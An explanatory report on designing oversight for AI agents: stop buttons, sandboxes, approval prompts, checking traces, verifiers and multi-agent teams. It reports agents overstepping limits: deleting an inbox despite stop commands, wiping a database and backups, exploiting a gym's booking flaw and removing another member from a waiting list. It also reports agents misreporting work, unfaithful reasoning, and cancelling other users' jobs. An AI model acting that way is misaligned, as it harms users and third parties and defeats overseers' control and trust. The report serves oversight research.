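Designers also have to decide what happens to the step in progress when a user stops the agent. Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should abort at once or finish the step, and how it might safely roll back what it has just done. The answer depends on the step. If a parent presses stop while the museum is processing a payment, abandoning the page could leave the family charged and without tickets, so the agent should finish, but an agent that is deleting files should stop immediately.

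A director of AI alignment at Meta was watching an agent built on OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, when it began deleting the contents of her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

She noticed the problem, understood it and reacted, as a supervisor should, but she had no control that worked. Wang and colleagues found that when people regained control of an agent, they usually had to do it from outside the interface they had been using to direct it. In an older case, police entered a German man's flat and unplugged an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at two in the morning, because he couldn't turn it off from his phone.

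Like a typed rule, a typed "stop" works only if the agent acts on it. A stop button is safer if ordinary software handles it, by ending the process or cancelling the agent's access whatever the model is doing. The button also has to be on the device the user is carrying.

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

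Users who are doing something else will notice problems later than the Meta director did, if at all. Magentic-UI marks a task that needs attention with a red dot, which most participants understood. Two of them still found it hard to work out what the agent had done while they were away.

### What an undo needs

PocketOS's Cursor agent deleted the company's database in about nine seconds, too quickly for a stop button to help. The deletion also removed the backups needed to reverse it. The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", but this explanation did not restore the data.

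Google's programming agent, Antigravity, similarly deleted a user's entire drive partition when it was supposed to clear one project's cache of temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

An agent's action can be undone only if there is something to restore from, so someone has to arrange for that before the agent starts work. There are several ways to do this, and some avoid the need to undo anything.

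| Method | How it works | With the museum trip | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The user sees the effect before it happens | The agent shows the basket with the date and total | It preserves nothing, so it helps only if someone reads it |
| Staged change | The agent prepares a change, and a separate step makes it take effect | The tickets wait in the basket until the parent pays | The agent may be able to take the second step too |
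| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated space | The browser has no access to the family's files or saved logins | It does not contain a payment or a message sent to somebody outside |
| Backup or version history | Somebody can restore an earlier state | A copy of the family calendar exists from before the agent edited it | The agent can reach the backup, or the latest changes are not in it |

Staging an agent's changes works only if someone reviews them. In one incident, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and queued instructions to move funds. Nobody noticed the instructions until cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 had left the wallet.

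Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox for a programming agent has to limit both files and network connections. With unrestricted network access, the agent could send out a secret key, perhaps because of instructions on a malicious web page. If it could change any file, it could also break out of the sandbox and regain that access. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its working directory and connect to approved servers, and anything else needs the user's permission. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. Because the agent can act within the limits without asking, it makes fewer permission requests, and Anthropic says the number fell by 84% in its own use.

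In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the passwords for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its changes to a separate program, which checks, for example, that they are going to the right branch and only then adds the password. A similar arrangement might also have saved PocketOS.

Auto mode lets Claude edit a project without review because version control keeps earlier versions of the program's files. But version control can restore only what a programmer has committed to it. Some commands discard all uncommitted work, so Anthropic has changed auto mode to make the classifier check for work that couldn't be restored before allowing them.

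Delaying deletion is another simple protection. iCloud's 30-day delay saved the Davidovs' photographs, and in that time even an inattentive user is likely to notice that 15 years of pictures are missing. If the company that hosted PocketOS's data had kept deleted databases and their backups for even a day, the agent's speed would have mattered much less.

None of these methods covers effects on other people. A museum may refuse a refund, the recipient of an email has already read it, and the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had no way to reverse the loss. For such actions, approval beforehand may be the only one of the three controls that works.

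### Fewer prompts or a person at each important step

Anthropic and Cursor have both decided to ask users to approve fewer actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Cursor made its own version the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Previously, about 40% of actions were blocked at some of the large companies Cursor works with.

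The argument for this approach is that people barely read routine requests, so removing them does little harm, and that limits that don't depend on people's attention handle the remaining risk better. Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experiment supports the first part of the argument rather strongly. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116. Adding a routine human check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

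The opposing argument is that a person should make some decisions whatever the classifier predicts. Tang, Chen and colleagues include disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms among these, since they involve value judgements and legal obligations. Their own participants often handled such decisions badly, and a classifier may well be better at catching the agent's mistakes. But approval can also establish that the user consents, which a classifier cannot do, because only the parents know whether they would pay $92 for a morning at the museum. Mozannar and colleagues heard requests for approval of payments and subscriptions from people who were otherwise happy to let the agent work on its own.

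The evidence for using fewer approval prompts also comes almost entirely from programming, where people can test a change before releasing it and can usually go back to an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that users may be slower to give up approving each action in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The companies that published the figures also sell the agents, and Cursor's article reports how often its classifier blocks an action but not how often it misses a dangerous one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

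On balance, the evidence favours removing routine approval requests, provided that firm limits replace them, and still requiring a person's approval for the few actions that are both consequential and hard to reverse. Both sides are closer to this view than their argument suggests, since neither wants an agent that asks about every click or one that empties a bank account without asking. They disagree mainly about which actions need approval and whether a model may decide that.

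For the museum trip, the agent could search and fill the basket without asking, using a card with a low limit and a browser without the family's logins. Before paying, it would ask once for approval, showing the seller, the day, the total and the refund terms. A parent should be more likely to read this single request than the last of sixty in an afternoon. The size of the difference is unknown, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment were not spending their own money and Operator's supervisors were watching a recording.

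## Checking what an agent has done

A parent who approved the payment may still want to check that the agent bought the right tickets. The most relevant of Microsoft's 2019 guidelines is number 11, "Make clear why the system did what it did". One explanation may be enough for a single recommendation, but an agent may have made dozens of searches, clicks and guesses, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

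Most agents therefore show a trace, which is a record of their plans, actions, reasons and screenshots. A user might consult it to see what the agent did, such as leaving the museum's website for a reseller's, to understand why it switched, or to verify that the family now has four valid tickets for Saturday morning. A trace can show every click, with a sensible reason for each, even if the agent bought tickets for Sunday.

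Guideline 11 covers only why a system acted. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux et al., 2025) describes a framework from Cisco that also covers how it acted. The framework's "clarity" principle calls for reasons and confidence levels, and its "traceability" principle calls for a log of actions. Both give users more to read, but users still have to work out whether the result is right.

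### What the final message leaves out

Many people read only the message an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs from a collection of 5,851 programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven.

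Some of this omission is welcome, since a summary with 59 entries would be too long. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the work. A user who had approved the plan might then take the summary as confirmation that the agent had followed it. The measure is crude because it compares only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

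Some agents' messages were plainly wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a numbered code proposal, but the log contained no command that would have created one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not estimate how common such errors are. The judgments of the language model they used to compare claims with logs often differed from a human coder's, and were usually too favorable to the agent when they did.

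### Small errors in long traces

A user can instead read the whole trace. In "Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight", Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington tested how well this works in three small studies of Magentic-UI. In the first study, 12 people ran the three errands described earlier.

| Errand | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
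| Add a pizza to a basket | 1 of 9 | A participant asked for two side dishes as well, and one item in the log never reached the basket |
| Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a youth price it could not find |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three people noticed the error, but none of them reached the right answer.

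Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several opened it only if the final answer looked odd. That saves time, but a total can look plausible even when one of the prices used to calculate it is a guess.

Most of a typical trace also doesn't help with checking. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs of web agents by hand. The average run had about 12 steps, only three of which contained anything needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, scrolling and loading pages.

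### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

A summary should help if it keeps the right three steps. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs, which they prepared by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For the museum tickets, a requirement might be that the date is Saturday, and an assumption might be that the family does not qualify for a residents' discount.

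Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Design | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This may be why the flowchart did worst. It can show that the agent checked the opening hours, which is sensible, but not that it read the hours for the wrong day. A full trace contains that detail, but it is hard to find, and a summary of the steps leaves it out.

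When the design left out the process, participants found the specification disconnected from the agent's work and went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. They liked the original Magentic-UI interface least on average, but those who ranked the designs for checking put it first because of its detail.

The percentages are only suggestive. Each design came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

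### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had found too little information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on the symbol brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

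| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the difference is roughly two thirds of the spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The minus sign here means that people took less time with the new interface.

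The accuracy effect of 0.18 amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. People also felt surer about the 11 wrong answers they accepted with the new interface.

A study of twelve people can reliably detect only very large effects. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might have made people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for time saved includes zero. The interval for confidence starts at 0.01, just above zero, and was calculated as if several answers from the same person came from different people. The study is therefore better evidence that a risk exists than of how large it is.

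Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, which shows only the web pages that support an agent's answer, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. The pages are live, so users can click around in them. In an experiment with 14 participants, correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary interface that had source links. Average confidence was also higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. The share of correct answers rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

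Saving time matters because few people will check an agent's work if checking takes longer than doing the task themselves. But greater confidence is useful only if people are also right more often, and neither study clearly shows that they are.

### Checks that cannot find the fault

People can also check diligently and still miss the problem. In an experiment for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

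Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

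A useful check is one that would come out differently if the agent had made a particular mistake. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing the code with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, since the total should be zero. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations properly. For the museum tickets, reading the date on the confirmation email is a good check, but asking the agent whether it is sure is a poor one.

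Experienced programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The one-in-11 figure comes from just six people, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

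### Unstated assumptions and changing goals

The result of an everyday errand can be harder to judge than a planted defect, because the right answer may depend on something the user never mentioned. In the first Magentic-UI study, an aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third the weekend price.

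The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less at the aquarium. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. Checking the arithmetic would reveal no error in either case.

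Listing the assumptions makes such choices visible, and several participants used the lists to find errors. But a list contains only the assumptions that somebody recognised as assumptions, so a short list may mean either that the task was simple or that the list is incomplete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test the lists separately from the rest of the interface, so it is unknown how much the lists helped.

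People also revise their idea of a correct result as they work. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". An automatic check can't determine whether five recipes are enough unless the user has decided. Other participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. A requirement written at the start can therefore be out of date by the end, and participants asked to be able to edit both the requirements and the assumptions.

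### Whether displayed reasoning is the real reason

Many agents also display their reasoning, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Feng and colleagues note that the benefits of showing an agent's thoughts depend on whether they are faithful. If they are not, an agent can appear to follow guideline 11 while giving its user the wrong explanation.

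A common test of a model's written reasoning puts a hint about the answer into the question and checks whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason in writing acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. It also describes models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning.

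Other tests alter a model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes inserting mistakes into it or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what it had written.

Even when a model does depend on its reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of the models' solutions to math problems and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one solution, a line about rechecking the problem's setup made no difference, while a similar-sounding line about the position of one point raised the probability of that answer from about 52% to 94%.

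Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the solution's final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

The experiment used small models, mathematics problems and non-human readers, so it is indirect evidence about a parent reading a shopping agent's notes. Other research is also more encouraging than the hint tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, and Du and colleagues cite findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task.

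Displayed reasoning is therefore useful for finding problems but is weak evidence that there are none. A note such as "I could not find the youth price, so I will estimate it" shows the user where to look, but the agent may also guess without leaving a note. The log of tool calls is more trustworthy because ordinary software records it, although it shows only what the agent did, not why.

### Automated checks against requirements

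Software can also do some of the checking. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges web agents after they finish. It works in several steps:

1. A language model writes a list of requirements from the user's request, before it sees what the agent did.
2. The verifier finds the screenshots most relevant to each requirement.
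3. It scores the requirements, and gives screenshots more weight than the agent's own claims.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
5. It decides separately whether the user got what they wanted.

The verifier scores the process and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right tickets but cannot get past a login page does well on process but fails on outcome. Separate scores help avoid the mistake people made with the flowcharts, which was to treat a reasonable process as a good result.

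The Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs as successes, while two older verifiers accepted at least 22% and 45%. It also agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another. The older verifiers used older models, which could explain part of the gap, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Universal Verifier's design. About half of the gain in agreement with human judges came from writing better requirements. A model writing requirements on its own often added some that the user had never stated.

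Screenshots cannot show some results, such as whether a program saved a file. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, presents a verifier that can inspect the files, databases and settings an agent leaves behind, as well as screenshots. The verifier does not count the agent's statement that it has finished as evidence, and it gives no verdict if it cannot settle a requirement.

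| | Android phone tasks | Desktop computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted by a model that looks at screenshots | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Tasks on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% |
| Share of those verdicts that were right | 95.1% | 88.7% |

Halving false successes is a solid improvement, and it makes sense to pass the undecided tasks to a person. But VeriCUA still accepted about one in seven failed desktop runs as successful. It also needs access to where the result is stored. A verifier could open the family's confirmation email, but not the museum's booking system.

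These experiments measured whether software judges runs correctly, not whether people make better decisions when they see its verdicts. Green ticks might make people more confident without improving their decisions, as may have happened with the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. In that study, a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's trace indicated success, even if the trace was wrong. Ticks based on independent evidence would deserve more trust, but users might still stop looking for anything missing from the list of requirements.

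The trace is still useful when people check the result, because someone who finds an error has to locate its cause. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a programming agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the same visible fault could come from many bugs.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for building checks into the work itself, because people tend to accept a finished result when reviewing it takes too much effort. For the museum tickets, software could compare the basket with the request just before payment. It could then show the parent any requirement it could not confirm, along with assumptions such as the missing residents' discount, while the order can still be changed for free.

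## Systems with several agents and several people

The software at the checkout can compare the basket with the family's request only if it still has the request. A single agent normally does. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass messages or control to one another, so the agent that pays may never have received what the parent typed.

The 2019 guidelines describe one system and one user, and leave gaps when there are several of either. Guideline 9 calls for efficient correction, but if one agent delegated a booking to another, the user may not know which one is responsible for fixing a mistake. Guideline 17 calls for global controls, but doesn't specify whose instructions an agent should follow when two parents give it conflicting ones. Guideline 18, on notifying users about changes, doesn't cover people who aren't users, such as a grandmother whose lunch date an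 agent has rescheduled.

### Who works for whom

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents can share a principal or have different ones, and this affects what can go wrong.

| Arrangement | With the museum trip | Who gives the orders | What is easily left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subordinate agents | A lead agent sends one agent to the museum's website and another to the family calendar | The family, through the lead agent | Which agent checks the finished order |
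| Peer agents | Separate agents for tickets, trains and lunch send each other messages | The family, but no agent outranks another | Which agent gives way when lunch and the tickets clash |
| Agents for different people | The family's agent deals with the museum's agent | The family directs one, the museum the other | What each agent may reveal or promise |

Magentic-UI, which has an orchestrator, is an example of the simplest case. Real errands can combine all three cases, as when a family's lead agent passes the ticket purchase to a travel company's agent, which then negotiates with the museum's agent.

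### From the family to the museum

Suppose a parent asks the family's agent for four refundable museum tickets for Saturday, for $100 at most and not before ten because the youngest child sleeps late. The family's agent delegates this to a booking agent, which deals with the museum's agent. The messages in the table are invented.

| | The parent's request | What the booking agent receives | What the museum's agent receives |
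|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not before ten | "Saturday morning" | "Earliest slot on Saturday" |
| Price | $100 at most, preferably less | "Budget $100" | "The customer will pay $100" |
| Refunds | Money back if a child is ill | "Refundable tickets" | "Flexible tickets" |
| Principal | The parent | The family's agent | A travel company |

The family can end up with four nine o'clock tickets that it can exchange but not return, even if no agent in this chain malfunctions. Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before.

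A claim can lose its source as agents pass it back to the user. If the museum's agent replies that flexible tickets are "as good as refundable", the booking agent may report that the tickets are refundable, and the family's agent may put a green tick beside the requirement. The parent can't tell that the tick is based on the seller's own description of the tickets.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of all these kinds. The study covered more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own principal, private documents and isolated workspace, and could reach the others only by message. Agents often dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price ceilings when they delegated a task. Some final records no longer showed whose instructions had authorised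 an action.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four websites. Agents also rarely contacted each other unless the task specified what the others had. One agent preparing a legal document listed an expert's report as "not provided", although it could have gotten the report by asking another agent in its directory.

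Passing everything on also causes problems. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers' agents their private spending rules. A museum's agent that learns the family will pay $100 has little reason to mention the $80 family ticket, and the parent would see four valid tickets within budget and no sign of a problem. In a similar case, two agents settled a dispute at $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause.

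The study shows which failures occur but not how often, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring failures out and relied partly on software to label them. It points to fairly simple remedies. Agents that produced matching records sometimes restated the agreement first ("Confirming the terms as I will file them"). The family's agent could do the same, and could keep the parent's original wording for a final comparison instead of relying on the last summary in the chain.

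### What the protocols carry

Two standards cover much of the communication in such a chain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to discover available tools, call them and read the results. Agent2Agent (A2A), which the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2025, lets agents advertise their abilities, exchange messages and report progress on tasks.

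Without these two protocols, every pair of products would need its own connection. But a message can arrive intact and still have no effect. In one of the tasks that Shekkizhar and colleagues set, a security agent answered "BLOCK" about a malicious software package, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The content of the messages affected the results, but replacing A2A with a direct relay made no systematic difference. The researchers recommend adding structured fields that record a claim's source and who may see it.

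Earlier researchers also tried to standardise the meaning of messages. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes two languages from that period, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which distinguished acts such as requesting and promising. These languages had separate messages for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". Agents built on language models mostly write to each other in ordinary prose, which can leave that difference unclear. Suppose somebody wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, but it might instead ask the visitor and explain who wants to know.

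Dignum and Dignum accept that older agents were limited because people had to program all their knowledge by hand. They suggest using language models for parts of a more explicit system, but they do not test the idea. For purchases, a small set of fixed message types seems worth the loss of flexibility, because the difference between "can you hold four tickets?" and "buy four tickets" should never be open to interpretation.

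Neither protocol determines what the family sees. Designers must still decide whether the parent learns that a second company is involved, which agent's approval request reaches the parent's phone, and who hears if the museum cancels.

### Finding the fault in a team

The incident taxonomy by Wang and colleagues does not cover failures wholly among agents, but Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Using six expert annotators, they examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They also found that teams of agents often did barely better than single agents on common benchmarks. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, so its failure frequencies are out of date, but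 newer teams still fail in all three ways.

Before intervening, a person has to find out which agent went wrong. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, and the developers described reading logs of 50 to 100 or more messages for a single task. The researchers then built AGDebugger, which shows the messages between agents and lets people rewind to any message, edit it and run the team again from there. A diagram shows how each new attempt branches from the last.

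Fourteen people with experience of language models tried it on two web searches that a team of five agents had got wrong. One search was for the batting record of a baseball player from 1977. In that search, the agents had exchanged 71 messages, misread a table and tended to answer with the figures of a more famous player.

Six participants only diagnosed the errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a simpler version. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Their diagnoses were equally good with both versions, though five of the six preferred AGDebugger. The other eight participants got a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer, and two of them succeeded.

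Those eight still rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5, because it let them test what would have happened if an agent had received a clearer instruction. That makes AGDebugger useful to developers, but it is less promising for a parent, who has neither a list of errors nor the right answer to aim for. Rewinding also restores only the agents, so AGDebugger can return a web agent to the page it was on but can't reverse a payment the agent has already made to the museum.

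### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also fail even when every agent does its own part properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents used Anthropic's models.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had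 to choose between them.

Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behaviour when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a team, as is a team's good result on a different task.

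Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research in the 1960s on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data. When they noticed that the software missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

Across the models, single agents had an average advantage of 24.1 points over teams. When the researchers held constant whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the original advantage.

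The figure is less exact than it looks. A language model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The attempts to close the gap are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. These are the results for sepsis.

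| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Agents share a group chat | Partly closed it for two models |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close it |
| Every programmer is told that safety is its personal responsibility | Did not close it |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Helped a little, inconsistently |
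| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Closed it for most models, unevenly for two |
| Safety lead and specification together | Closed it reliably |

Making one agent responsible mostly worked, while making everyone responsible failed. The lead had both a duty to look at the finished product and the power to change it. Reviewers of single parts did not have both, nor did a manager waiting for reports. The specification seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part. On the news task, the combination again did best, though one model's team stayed 8 points behind.

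For the museum trip, this suggests assigning one agent to compare the whole order with the parent's request and letting it stop the payment. Telling every agent to fix whatever it notices would be a mistake. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and several of the worst single-agent incidents began when an agent went beyond its task.

### One agent each or one for everyone

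A safety lead is possible because the whole team works for the same user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups in which each person has their own agent and all of them need the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, separate agents generally did worse than a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

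| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need a place at a full clinic | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the computing setting, larger groups became passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on models from OpenAI and Alibaba instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, but that doesn't help a user whose job was cancelled.

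In the fourth setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person in the group had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents sent the request to the agent that checked out in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but that agent had the request in its working text by the time it paid in only 47% to 67%. The group honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the paying agent had received it this way, and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not. For example, a grandmother's agent could report that she has to eat at noon, and the parent's agent could book a noon museum slot before reading the message.

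Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with different remedies. With Opus 5, 45.5% of these orders succeeded when rerun without changes, so luck played a large part. The success rate was almost the same, 47.4%, when only a lead agent could check out, but it rose to 73.1% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Sonnet 5, the block raised the success rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

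Yet a lead helped a great deal with the computing budget. Groups of four and eight agents even beat the coordinator when their lead was told to rank jobs by value. The agents in that task lacked priorities, whereas in the food orders they lacked information that was already available to them. More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only leave shared notes did better than those that could also message each other (81.0% against 69.5%).

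These experiments used no real people, and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request at once. Many groups could not use a coordinator. A family might let a single agent see everyone's diaries, but it would not want the museum's agent to represent both the museum and the family. When people must use separate agents, a block like the one at checkout looks promising because the booking platform enforces it, so nobody has to trust another person's agent.

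### The gym member on the waiting list

An agent can also affect people who, unlike those sharing a booking, have not chosen to take part. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian man named Andrew who asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude to get him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes months earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another member from the waiting list, which Andrew had never asked it to do and which, as described earlier, it could not undo.

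An approval step might have stopped the removal, but Andrew was the wrong person to ask. Approval works for a purchase because the person who consents also pays. Andrew stood to gain from a shorter queue, and a less scrupulous user might have agreed. The early bookings raise the same problem, since they took places from other members without changing anyone's entry, and a user who saw them in a trace might have been pleased.

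The gym has to provide most of the protection. Its software should not let one member's login change another member's booking, whether a person or an agent is using that login. The gym could also notify anyone who loses a place and keep a record so that staff can restore it. The agent's developer can help by designing the agent to leave other people's entries alone, but the member on the waiting list cannot check whether the developer has done so.

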